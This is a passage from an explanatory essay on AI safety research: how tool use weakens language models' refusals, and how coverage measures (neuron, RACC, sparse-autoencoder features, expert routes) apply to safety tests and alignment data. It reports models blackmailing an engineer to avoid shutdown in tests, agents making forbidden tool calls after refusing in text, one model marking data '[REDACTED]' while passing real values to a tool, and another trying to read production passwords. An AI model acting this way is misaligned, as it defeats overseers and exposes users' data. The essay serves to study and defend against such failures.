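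Tools can weaken refusals even when the harmful output is still text. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful questions about pictures, such as how to pick the pocket of the person shown. The tools could only examine the picture, for example by zooming in or reading text in it. All 11 models refused less often when they had tools. The increases in the rate of failing to refuse were fairly small for recent commercial models: from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The largest increase was from 38.7% to 51.3%, for GLM-5V-Turbo.

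The information the tools returned apparently did not cause the failures, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture led to almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% and 34.0%). Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request gets lost as tool results accumulate. Among requests that a model refused without tools, failures became more common as it made more tool calls. But the causation could run the other way, because a model that refuses immediately does not call tools. More convincingly, they found that repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average.

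Turning a model into an agent can also make it safer. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares science agents with the models they run on. Running GPT-5.2 inside an agent called CACTUS reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 56% to 36%. Another agent, DrugAgent, increased the attack success rate by 70 percentage points in one test. On direct requests, DrugAgent running GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused much less often than the model alone (8.7% against 46.0%), but it also gave harmful answers slightly less often (1.3% against 2.7%), so counting refusals is a poor substitute for checking what an agent does.

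### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text and tool calls in each run separately. They tested six models in settings such as a pharmaceutical company and a law firm, with mock tools and requests for data or actions that the rules prohibited. Some of the 17,420 usable runs had legitimate requests. The table covers the harmful requests, with about 750 runs for each model and system prompt.

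| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt, % | Refused in text but made a forbidden call, neutral prompt, % | Same, with safety reminders, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 21 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 4 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 7 | 4 |

These models have since had successors, so the figures describe early 2026. Most of Claude's advantage came from making fewer tool calls, since it made none in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time.

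The percentages in the third column are low partly because some models rarely refused in text. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and also made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%).

Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they seem. The benchmark scores the last message, after all tool calls have finished, and in four of the six settings every call to a data-access tool counts as forbidden. A model could therefore look up a record, see that it was confidential and decline to share it. With safety reminders, 167 of the 219 contradictory runs contained exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira consider such runs hard to explain as exploration, but a single lookup followed by a refusal is what one would expect if the model read the record before deciding whether to share it.

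Other cases are harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced sensitive data with "[REDACTED]" in its text while passing the real values to a tool. In one run, Claude identified a request as a jailbreak, wrote that it should follow proper security practices, and then tried to read four production passwords and keys. To justify this, it said the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the attempt. Across the experiment, blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted such calls about as often as before.

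### How a tool description weakens refusal

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same requests and changed only the surrounding text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To find the cause, they computed a refusal direction from chat inputs, much as Arditi and colleagues had. They then measured how well it separated harmful from harmless requests as they added each part of the agent's input. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

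| Input to Llama-3.1-8B | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.927 |
| Plus a description of the agent's role | 0.933 |
| Plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 |
| Plus tool descriptions in JSON | 0.740 |
| All of these, with the tool descriptions in plain text | 0.885 |
| All of these, in JSON with nonsense words | 0.776 |

The plain-text version removed the brackets and data types but kept the meaning, so the bank's tool would become "transfer(account, amount): send money to an account". The nonsense version kept the JSON but replaced the meaningful words. Plain text restored most of the separation, while nonsense words restored little, so the notation mattered more than what the tools did. A chat input padded to a similar length scored 0.916, so length wasn't the main cause. Two other models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

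Pan and colleagues suggest that training models to use tools teaches them to associate JSON descriptions with taking action. They built a safeguard, SafeKeep, that first gives the model plain-text tool descriptions and has it judge whether the request is safe. The model gets the JSON version only if it judges the request safe. SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models.

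Experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that a weaker refusal signal only partly explains unsafe tool calls. In four of their five models, activation along the refusal direction was lower with tools than in chat. Restoring it to the chat level prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of those in the other models. It did so mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool, and when the models still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The direction may also be a poor measure of refusal in some models, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often rather than less.

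### What Anthropic's training data left out

Anthropic has described a gap of this kind in its Claude 4 models. In tests, the company placed the models in fictional workplaces where they could use tools and had a reason to misbehave. They sometimes did, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the great majority of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chat without agentic tool use. The paper doesn't give an exact share and covers only Anthropic's models.

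The researchers considered three explanations: alignment training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training for other abilities had caused it, or safety training had not covered such situations and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its training were partly tied to the name. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also improved behaviour, which suggests that expectations from pretraining played a role.

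The case against the second explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, but the run they describe used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so we can't tell from it whether reinforcement learning on coding or other skills caused the problem.

They also took chat-based safety tasks for reinforcement learning, added tool definitions and made the system prompts more varied and complex, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task. Scores on the agent tests then improved slightly but significantly faster. Since the tool definitions and system prompts changed together, the experiment doesn't separate their effects. An effect from the unused definitions would make sense if Pan and colleagues are right about notation, because a model that practises refusing with JSON in its input could learn that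 a tool description is not a reason to act.

### Safety that carried over from chat

Kutasov and colleagues also found that chat data alone can improve behaviour with tools. They started from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

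They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice but takes no action itself. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. As the last step in preparing the data, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

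Explanations carry over better than examples of good behaviour, plausibly because the reason not to blackmail someone is the same in an email, a tool call or a piece of advice. Kutasov and colleagues similarly think that the advice data teaches ethical reasoning, but they haven't established the mechanism. A model trained on examples can instead learn to open its answer to a harmful question with an apology, and Qi and colleagues' work on the first few tokens suggests that much of safety training has this effect. A tool call opens with different tokens, so the habit may not apply.

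The advice data resembled the tests more than the change of format suggests. In both, someone could reach a goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The tests concern the model's own misconduct more than its help with a user's harmful request, and passing them doesn't rule out other failures. Anthropic reports in a later post that agents behaved in concerning ways in newly written simulated deployments.

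Other studies find that safety training partly carries over to tool use. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained to resist harmful requests from users did much better than untrained models against malicious instructions hidden in tool results, but still missed some attacks. Models trained on both kinds of threat did best. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut in which agents' safety training survived later training for helpfulness, though the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed from that in chat.

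### Coverage of tool sequences

The simplest measure of an agent's test coverage is the share of its tools that the tests call. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), the tests call only three of an agent's ten tools, so tool coverage is 0.3. The paper notes that this measure ignores how the agent uses each tool, so one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones.

A stricter measure looks at the order of calls. *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025) counts pairs of calls that occur one after the other. Suppose the bank's agent has three tools: *balance*, *transfer* and *log*. There are nine ordered pairs, including a tool followed by itself. Two tests produce these sequences:

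- *balance*, *transfer*, *log*
- *balance*, *log*

The tests use all three tools, so tool coverage is complete. But they cover only three of the nine pairs: *balance* then *transfer*, *transfer* then *log*, and *balance* then *log*. The missing pairs include *transfer* then *transfer*, which the model in the bank experiment used to get around the limit. A third test with two transfers, even of $10 each, would cover that pair, but it would reveal the problem only if the request gave the model a reason to split a payment.

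Testing only pairs of neighbouring calls also misses some risks. An agent might read a patient's record, make several harmless calls and then email the record to a stranger. The same paper also uses pairs of calls that share state, even if other calls come between them. It reports that tests written by a language model without guidance covered fewer neighbouring pairs than randomly generated tests. A developer who asks a model to write safety tests could therefore end up with many versions of the same few sequences.

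There are too many possible sequences of tool calls to test them all. Ten tools allow 100,000 sequences of five calls and 10⁴² sequences of 42 calls. *VeriGrey* (2026) instead records which tools an agent calls in response to each test prompt, then uses those records to choose promising prompts to vary further.

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) represents a workflow as a graph of agents and tools, and checks whether tests exercise each agent, each handover between agents, and each permitted or restricted tool connection. Including restricted connections matters for safety because tests of ordinary tasks may never give an agent a reason to try a tool it shouldn't use.

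Existing tests seem to leave large gaps. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) derives safety rules from current benchmarks, then generates test cases to find unsafe behaviour that those rules don't cover. In an email setting, it reports uncovered rates of 28% to 56%, depending on the model.

The software around the model needs testing too, because it controls what happens to each tool call. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examines the points in real agent programs where the next step depends on the model's output. Of 165 such points in the code that handles tool actions, the developers' tests exercised every outcome for 63, some outcomes for 38, and none for 64.

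## How could coverage be measured?

An agent program has explicit decision points, so developers can count how many outcomes their tests exercise. A neural network has far fewer of these points. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested image classifiers, steering systems and malware detectors, and found that a single random input usually ran all the code. The same input activated fewer than 10% of the network's neurons, the small units that each compute one number. The code mostly multiplies and adds, while the network's learned behaviour comes from its weights.

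### From lines of code to neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test input. For a set of neurons *N* and a set of inputs *T*,

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

In their example, a picture of a red car activates five of a small network's eight neurons, so coverage is 0.625.

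They also imagine a network with one neuron for noses and another for red, which mistakes a clown for a car when both neurons are active. An ordinary face and a red car are enough to cover both neurons, so neuron coverage would not expose this fault. As with the two *if* statements in the first section, the fault appears only when a single input meets both conditions.

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed five finer measures. Some are based on how strongly each neuron responds, and others on which neurons respond most. Later researchers added measures that treat a whole layer's output as one point. A toy network with neurons A and B in its first layer and C and D in its second is enough to compare them. During training, every neuron's output stayed between 0 and 10. On one test input, A, B, C and D output 2, 7, 1 and 9. On a second, they output 3, 12, 8 and 6.

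| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 5 | Neurons that exceed 5 at least once | 3 of 4 |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 2 | Halves of each neuron's training range that an output falls in | 5 of 8 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Ends of the training range that an output goes beyond | 1 of 8 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons that exceed the top of their training range | 1 of 4 |
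| Top-1 neuron coverage | Neurons that are the most active in their layer at least once | 3 of 4 |
| Top-1 neuron patterns | Different sequences of most active neurons | 2 (B–D and B–C) |
| TensorFuzz coverage, distance 6 | Clusters of layer outputs that lie further apart than 6 | 3 |
| NLC | Sum of the sizes of all covariances within each layer | 34 |

The last three results are not shares. NLC, for instance, grows as the outputs vary more and has no natural maximum. (A covariance measures how far two neurons' outputs vary together.)

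Other measures deal with combinations of neurons. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes DeepCT, which counts combinations of neurons within a layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes a criterion, borrowed from software testing, that requires tests to show that each neuron in one layer can by itself affect each neuron in the next.

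The two top-*k* measures come closest to what a router does in an MoE model. If the router's chosen experts replace the most active neurons, top-*k* neuron coverage becomes the share of experts used, and a top-*k* pattern becomes a route. Experts are also easier to count than neurons because an expert either runs or doesn't, so nobody has to pick a threshold.

However, patterns soon become too specific to be useful. Ma and colleagues ran 10,000 handwritten digits through a network with 52 neurons and found 76 top-1 patterns. When they ran 5,000 photographs through ResNet-50, which has 94,059 neurons, they found 4,999. Nearly every photograph had its own pattern, so the count revealed little beyond the number of photographs. Language models are much larger still, so they would probably have the same problem.

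### Neuron coverage in language models

To measure *k*-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, a developer has to know each neuron's range over the training data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, rule these measures out for language models because finding the ranges would take too long. They needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 queries, which they estimate to be 0.0002% of the training data. The main obstacle to finding the ranges is having to run all the training text through the finished model, since the ranges themselves take only two numbers per neuron to store. Zhou and colleagues keep the other five measures in the table.

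Coverage measures can also fail by reaching their maximum too easily. In later tests on three 7-billion-parameter chat models, every basic set of harmful prompts already gave plain neuron coverage of at least 99%, so further prompts could add almost nothing.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a layer's whole output separates kinds of request quite well. They ran four sets of 200 queries through Llama-2-7B-chat: ordinary questions, paraphrases of them, harmful requests that the model refuses, and the same kind of harmful requests with a jailbreak suffix. In an early layer, the two harmful sets formed one cluster. By the final layer they had separated, while the ordinary questions stayed with their paraphrases throughout. A coverage measure could therefore count regions in the space of layer outputs instead of neurons.

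### RACC

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, developed such a measure for safety tests. They set three requirements for it:

- rephrasing a prompt that is already in the test set should add almost no coverage;
- harmless prompts should add almost none either;
- prompts that succeed as jailbreaks should add a lot.

RACC starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, drawn evenly from the categories of harm that the tester cares about. The model reads each one, and RACC records its internal state *h* at a middle layer. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the 64 directions along which these states vary most. A new prompt *x* gets a score on each direction $v_j$:

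$$f_j(x) = v_j \cdot (h(x) - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the average state for the calibration prompts. If the state had only two numbers, with a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a prompt 5 above the average on both, the score would be 3 + 4 = 7. RACC also sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters by their scores. It then computes six kinds of coverage for a test set:

| Criterion | An item counts as covered if | Items |
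|---|---|---|
| Safety feature | some prompt scores above 5 on the direction | 64 directions |
| Top-*k* feature | the direction is among some prompt's two highest | 64 directions |
| Feature intensity | some prompt's score falls in the interval | 640 intervals, ten per direction |
| Semantic cluster | the cluster is the nearest one for some prompt | 32 clusters |
| Pairwise concept | one prompt scores above 2.5 on both directions | 2,016 pairs |
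| Cluster boundary | some prompt is nearest to the cluster but more than 8 from its centre | 32 clusters |

A prompt that scores 7 on one direction, 3 on another and less than 2.5 on the rest covers one direction by the first criterion and one pair by the fifth. The sixth criterion is meant to find unusual prompts, on the theory that attacks often work in regions between the familiar kinds of request. Wei and colleagues compute everything at layers 15 to 18 of 32 and average the results.

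To test the three requirements, they started with a basic set of harmful prompts and changed it in several ways. All the additions were the same size, so the differences between them can't be due to a bigger test set. Ma and colleagues had seen coverage rise when they added adversarial images to their test sets, but this also doubled the number of images. The next table shows the average change in the six RACC criteria and the five neuron measures across Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. SorryBench and ORBench are collections of harmful prompts.

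| Change to the basic set | RACC, SorryBench, % | Neurons, SorryBench, % | RACC, ORBench, % | Neurons, ORBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add new harmful prompts | +5.8 | +8.8 | +11.0 | +7.9 |
| Add rephrased prompts | +1.7 | +7.8 | +6.7 | +21.7 |
| Add harmless prompts | +0.8 | +21.6 | +2.7 | +43.3 |
| Add successful jailbreaks | +7.7 | +9.6 | +17.9 | +12.9 |
| Replace some prompts with harmless ones | −4.9 | +16.8 | −9.6 | +30.4 |

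RACC's clearest advantage over the neuron measures is that it ignores harmless prompts, which increase their coverage the most. It meets the other two requirements less fully. On ORBench, rephrased prompts added more than half as much coverage as new ones. Successful jailbreaks added more than other new prompts on average, but for Vicuna on SorryBench the two gains were nearly equal (7.63% and 7.62%).

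The fixed thresholds also suit some models better than others. Qwen's scores were so high that the basic ORBench set already covered every direction and every pair, so coverage on two of the six criteria could not rise any further. Wei and colleagues offer a version that sets the thresholds from the calibration set.

RACC rises with the variety of prompts in a test set as well as with their number. Compared with sets of 100 prompts from two categories of harm, sets of the same size scored 21% higher with five categories and 52% higher with ten. The neuron measures hardly changed across these sets.

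Wei and colleagues used RACC and neuron measures to rank batches of prompts from a pool in which half were useful and the rest were rephrased or harmless. The first half of a random ranking would contain about half of the useful prompts. The first half of RACC's ranking contained 70% of them on SorryBench and 67% on ORBench. The neuron measures reached only 25% and 38%, because they ranked the harmless prompts higher. From another pool, in which 70% of the attacks were failures, RACC had selected about 110 successful attacks by the halfway point, compared with about 89 for the neuron measures.

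Calling RACC's directions "safety" directions is a little misleading. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. RACC's calibration set contains only harmful requests, so the analysis finds how these differ from one another, and a direction may simply separate fraud from weapons. Another experiment by Wei and colleagues fits this reading: coverage was about 25% lower when the test prompts came from categories outside the calibration set than when both used the same categories. A tester who leaves a kind of harm out of the calibration set will therefore get a poor measure of coverage for that harm.

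The calibration set can be small. RACC could mostly distinguish successful jailbreaks from rephrased prompts with 20 calibration prompts, but not with ten, which differ from their average in at most nine directions.

RACC measures how varied a set of safety tests is, and its results don't depend on the data used in alignment training. Applying its six criteria to the alignment data still wouldn't show which pathways that data used, because RACC uses the residual stream, and two routes through different experts in an MoE model can produce nearly the same stream.

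The first requirement works against coverage of pathways, because RACC is designed to give rephrased prompts little credit. Those prompts may be among the most useful additions to a test set for measuring pathways, since a paraphrase can send a request through different experts. The repair by Liang and colleagues also generalized much better to new requests than to new disguises.

### Feature coverage of training data

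Researchers have measured the coverage of post-training data with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express a model's internal state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. These items are called features, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as questions about burglary. A dataset covers a feature if at least one example activates it strongly enough.

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, chose training examples using a dictionary of 131,072 sparse autoencoder features from Llama-3.1-8B. The simpler of their two methods goes through a dataset from the longest instruction to the shortest and keeps an example if it activates any feature that no chosen example has activated. If the chosen examples activate features 1, 2 and 3, the method skips an example that activates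 only features 2 and 3 but keeps one that activates features 3 and 4.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the chosen examples and tested it on instructions a program can check, such as using a certain word three times. With 3,000 examples from a collection of 70,000, the model followed 34.8% of the test prompts, nearly as many as with the whole collection (35.5%). Other ways of choosing 3,000 examples gave 25% to 31%. On a second collection, picking the 3,000 or 5,000 examples with the longest instructions worked slightly better than this method.

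The number of features in a text correlated with its length at 0.92, so a developer who maximises feature coverage will tend to choose long examples. A fair comparison would therefore hold the total number of tokens fixed. Yang and colleagues also tested instruction following and general knowledge, but these tests are weak evidence of whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define a measure of training coverage that they call feature activation coverage. It needs a large reference set of text about the task, and a language model that decides which features are relevant. Then

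$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{\text{relevant features that the training data activates}}{\text{relevant features that the reference set activates}}$$

If the reference set activates 200 relevant features and the training data activates 150 of those, FAC is 0.75 and 50 features are missing. For each missing feature, a language model writes candidate examples from a description of the feature. The method picks one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, shows both to the language model as a contrast, and prompts it for more examples. It keeps only the new examples that activate the feature strongly enough.

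One of the four tasks was recognising toxic requests. The missing features for this task included features for questions about whom to rob and how to cheat in an exam. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the new examples raised its score from 39.0 to 62.6 out of 100, compared with 58.8 for the best competing method. Across training sets, the correlation between FAC and the score was 0.95.

A correlation like that could arise because better methods happen to produce more varied data. Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by filling 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the gaps. The score rose with each increase, even when they kept the number of examples at 200, so covering more features did help on this task.

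A model that recognises a toxic request may still not refuse it. FAC also can't detect a gap in the training data if the reference set has the same gap. For example, if neither contains requests in Welsh, FAC won't count them as missing.

Feature coverage seems to describe the content of the data more than the workings of one model. Li and colleagues found that Llama's features were 1.6 to 5.1 points better than Qwen's own for choosing what to add to Qwen's training data, so the measure is easy to reuse across models. But two examples can activate the same feature after passing through different experts, so a developer who wants to know whether training reached every expert has to count the experts that the training examples pass through.

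### Counting experts, pairs and routes

Three simple measures would do this. They are illustrations, not established standards.

**Expert coverage** is the share of routed experts that process at least *m* tokens of the alignment data:

$$C_m = \frac{\text{experts that process at least } m \text{ tokens}}{\text{all routed experts}}$$

**Pair coverage** is the share of expert pairs in consecutive layers that at least one token uses together.

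**Traffic coverage** is the share of tokens in actual use whose whole route occurred in training. A developer can compute it separately for harmful requests, which would otherwise be too small a fraction of the total to affect the result much.

For example, a model with two layers of four experts that chooses one expert per layer has 16 possible routes. If four training tokens take the routes 1-1, 2-2, 3-3 and 4-4, they use all eight experts but only 4 of the 16 routes. Expert coverage is then 100% for *m* = 1 and zero for *m* = 2. If 90 of 100 tokens from users take one of the four trained routes and the other ten take route 1-2, traffic coverage is 90%. If an attacker finds a wording that sends every token along 1-2, traffic coverage for that attack is zero, although training used both experts on that route.

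A pair is the same as a route when there are two layers, but not when there are three. For example, if the training tokens take routes 1-1-1 and 2-1-2, they cover both adjacent pairs in route 1-1-2 (1-1 and 1-2), but none of them takes that route.

The measures also apply to layer skipping, with "run" and "skip" in place of the experts. FlexiDepth can skip 16 of Llama's layers, so those layers have 32 possible outcomes. Llama's alignment training ran every layer, so it covered the 16 "run" outcomes and none of the 16 "skip" outcomes.

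With *m* = 1, expert coverage is too easy to achieve. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) recorded which experts a 35-billion-weight model used on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of code. On each kind of text, every expert in a typical layer ran at least once, and no layer had more than one idle expert. But the less-used half of the experts handled only 11% of the routing on Wikipedia text and 19% on code. The 64 busiest experts for code also overlapped with the 64 busiest for Wikipedia text less than two randomly chosen sets would.

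One option, drawn from model compression, is to set *m* to at least the number of dimensions in an expert's input. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that the usual statistics for rounding an expert's weights become unreliable if the expert processes fewer tokens than this, because some directions of the input never occur in the sample.

The same argument applies to training. Under plain gradient descent, each token changes an expert's first weight matrix *W* by a multiple of $d_t x_t^{\mathsf T}$, where $x_t$ is the token's input and $d_t$ is the error signal that reaches the layer. After *n* tokens, the total change is

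$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t x_t^{\mathsf T}$$

where *η* is the learning rate. For an input *x* at right angles to all *n* inputs, $\Delta W x$ is zero, so this matrix treats it exactly as it did before training. If inputs have 2,048 dimensions and the expert processed 100 safety tokens, at least 1,948 dimensions are of this kind. The usual optimisers rescale each weight's update separately, which makes the result only approximate, and real inputs tend to share directions. Still, a threshold near the input's dimension has a better justification than *m* = 1.

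An expert also has many neurons, and a token may use only some of them. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selects between 1% and 12.5% of the neurons for each domain and finds that a minority of experts contain most of the selected neurons, while many contain few or none. A log of the experts used could therefore show that safety data reached an expert without showing that the data used the neurons that matter.

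### Estimating how many routes training missed

Traffic coverage requires a record of actual use, which a developer doesn't have before release. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only the training log. It gives the probability that the next token takes a route that has not occurred so far:

$$P(\text{unseen route}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens observed and $N_1$ is the number of routes that occurred exactly once. If 80,000 routes occurred once in 1,000,000 tokens, the estimate is 8%.

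The formula uses routes seen only once to estimate how often the next token will take an unseen route. This works because each token in the log can stand in for the next one to arrive. If we remove a token, its route is missing from the rest of the log only if that route occurred once. Doing this for each of the million tokens in turn gives a missing route 80,000 times, or 8% of the time.

In the example with four tokens on four routes, every route occurred once, so the estimated share of traffic on unseen routes is 100%. Four observations are far too few for a precise estimate, but the result at least suggests that much of the traffic could take unseen routes, which complete expert coverage doesn't reveal. The estimate doesn't show how many unseen routes there are, which could be anywhere from a few common ones to billions of rare ones.

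Measurements on a real model suggest that the share can be much higher than 8%. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 24 layers of 16 experts each. They counted only the highest-scoring expert in each layer as part of a route, which still leaves about 10²⁹ possible routes. They then plotted the share of tokens that followed the most common routes, a measure close to traffic coverage. Tokens clustered on a tiny fraction of the possible routes, and some routes specialised in punctuation, names or verbs of speech.

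Even a tiny fraction of 10²⁹ routes can be a large number. Gu and colleagues report that the entropy of the routes, which measures how widely the tokens spread across them, is 22.20 bits for about seven million tokens. If every token had its own route, the entropy would be the base-2 logarithm of seven million, or about 22.74 bits. Assuming the reported entropy was calculated directly from the route counts, the shortfall of 0.54 bits limits how many tokens can have shared a route. The shortfall is the average of log₂ *c* over all tokens, where *c* is the number of times a token's route occurs. Since log₂ *c* is zero for a unique route and at least one for a repeated route, at most about 54% of the tokens shared a route and at least about 46% had a route to themselves.

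The next token would then have roughly a 50% or greater chance of taking a new route, even after seven million tokens, according to the Good–Turing formula. These figures are approximate because seven million is rounded. The true chance would be higher for complete routes, since the model actually runs four experts per layer.

Expert coverage is thus close to 100% with almost any dataset, while route coverage can be low however much data there is. Developers would learn more from a measure between the two, such as a count of the expert sequences used across a few consecutive layers. If DeepSeek-MoE-16B chose its experts evenly and independently, a million tokens would use each two-layer sequence about 8,800 times on average, each four-layer sequence 77 times and each six-layer sequence less than once. For a safety dataset of that size, sequences of four or five layers would be long enough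 that the data could miss some, but short enough that it could cover most of them.

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that all tokens, including future ones, are independent draws from one fixed distribution. But tokens in the same conversation are not independent. If an unusual phrase occurs twice in one conversation and takes the same route both times, that route no longer counts as seen once, even if no other conversation used it, so the estimate comes out too low. A better version removes one whole conversation at a time and counts the tokens in it whose routes occur in no other conversation.

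Attackers break the second assumption because they look for wordings unlike those in the training data. An estimate of 8% for ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks.

Retraining the router changes which routes the same text takes, so the old counts no longer describe the model. Freezing the router doesn't fully prevent this. The developer can pass the alignment data through the finished model and count again, which gives a valid estimate of how often similar text will take a route absent from the new log.

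But the new log doesn't show which experts training updated. If a token took route 1-1 during training but takes route 1-2 in the finished model, the new log lists 1-2 as seen, although that token never updated expert 2 in the second layer. A developer therefore needs one log from training, to show which experts the safety data updated, and another from the finished model, to show which routes similar requests now take.

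## Does higher coverage mean a safer model?

Safety data might reach 70% of a model's experts, or 95%. Raising that figure is worthwhile only if higher coverage goes with fewer failures. Higher training coverage might reduce the number of failures, and higher test coverage might help an evaluation find them. Researchers have mostly studied test coverage, and they have studied it longest in ordinary software.

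### Coverage and faults in software

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the tests that came with five large Java programs. The suites had fixed sizes ranging from 3 to 3,000 tests, with 1,000 suites of each size per program. To measure how many faults each suite could catch, they used a tool to plant small errors in the programs, such as a changed constant or a reversed condition. A suite caught an error if at least one of its tests then failed.

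Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the correlation between coverage and fault detection with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. If τ is 0.8, the suite with higher coverage also catches more faults in about 90% of pairs of suites. If τ is 0, it does so in half. The table gives τ for statement coverage when suites of all sizes are compared together.

| Program | Coverage and share of all faults caught | Coverage and share caught in the code that ran |
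|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The first column is high partly because a test suite can't catch a fault in code it never runs. The second counts only faults in code the suite ran, so it measures how thoroughly the tests checked that code. In HSQLDB, a database program, suites with higher coverage caught a smaller share of these faults.

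Larger test suites tend to have more coverage and catch more faults, so size could explain much of the correlation between the two. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell, and for Joda Time it dropped to about zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with all faults fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size. Stricter kinds of coverage, such as branch coverage, predicted faults no better than statement coverage.

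At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported a strong correlation across 250 Java projects. Gopinath and Holmes later co-wrote a reply to both studies, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). It argues that random suites of a fixed size are a poor model of testing. Developers write tests for code that no test has run yet, rather than aiming for a set number, so coverage and the number of tests rise together. If coverage helps by prompting people to write more tests, holding the number fixed hides part of the benefit.

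Using 231 real faults, Chen and colleagues compared random test suites with suites of the same size built by adding a test only if it increased coverage. On average, the suites chosen for coverage were more likely to catch the fault. But suites built only until they reached full coverage missed many faults that the developers' complete test suites caught. It therefore makes sense to use coverage to choose a fixed number of tests, but not to stop testing just because coverage has reached 100%.

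### Coverage and faults in neural networks

Early work on neuron coverage reported that tests with high coverage exposed many errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that they did so because they came from a search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network. Such examples exist almost everywhere in the space that coverage measures divide up, so the search would probably have found them without using coverage. With natural inputs, the same researchers found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs the network got wrong, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022).

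*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with robustness across image classifiers. One measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an input must change before the network makes a mistake. Networks with higher neuron coverage had slightly lower scores, with correlations of −0.16 to −0.29. Of the other coverage measures, only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with the score, and only weakly and on one of the two datasets.

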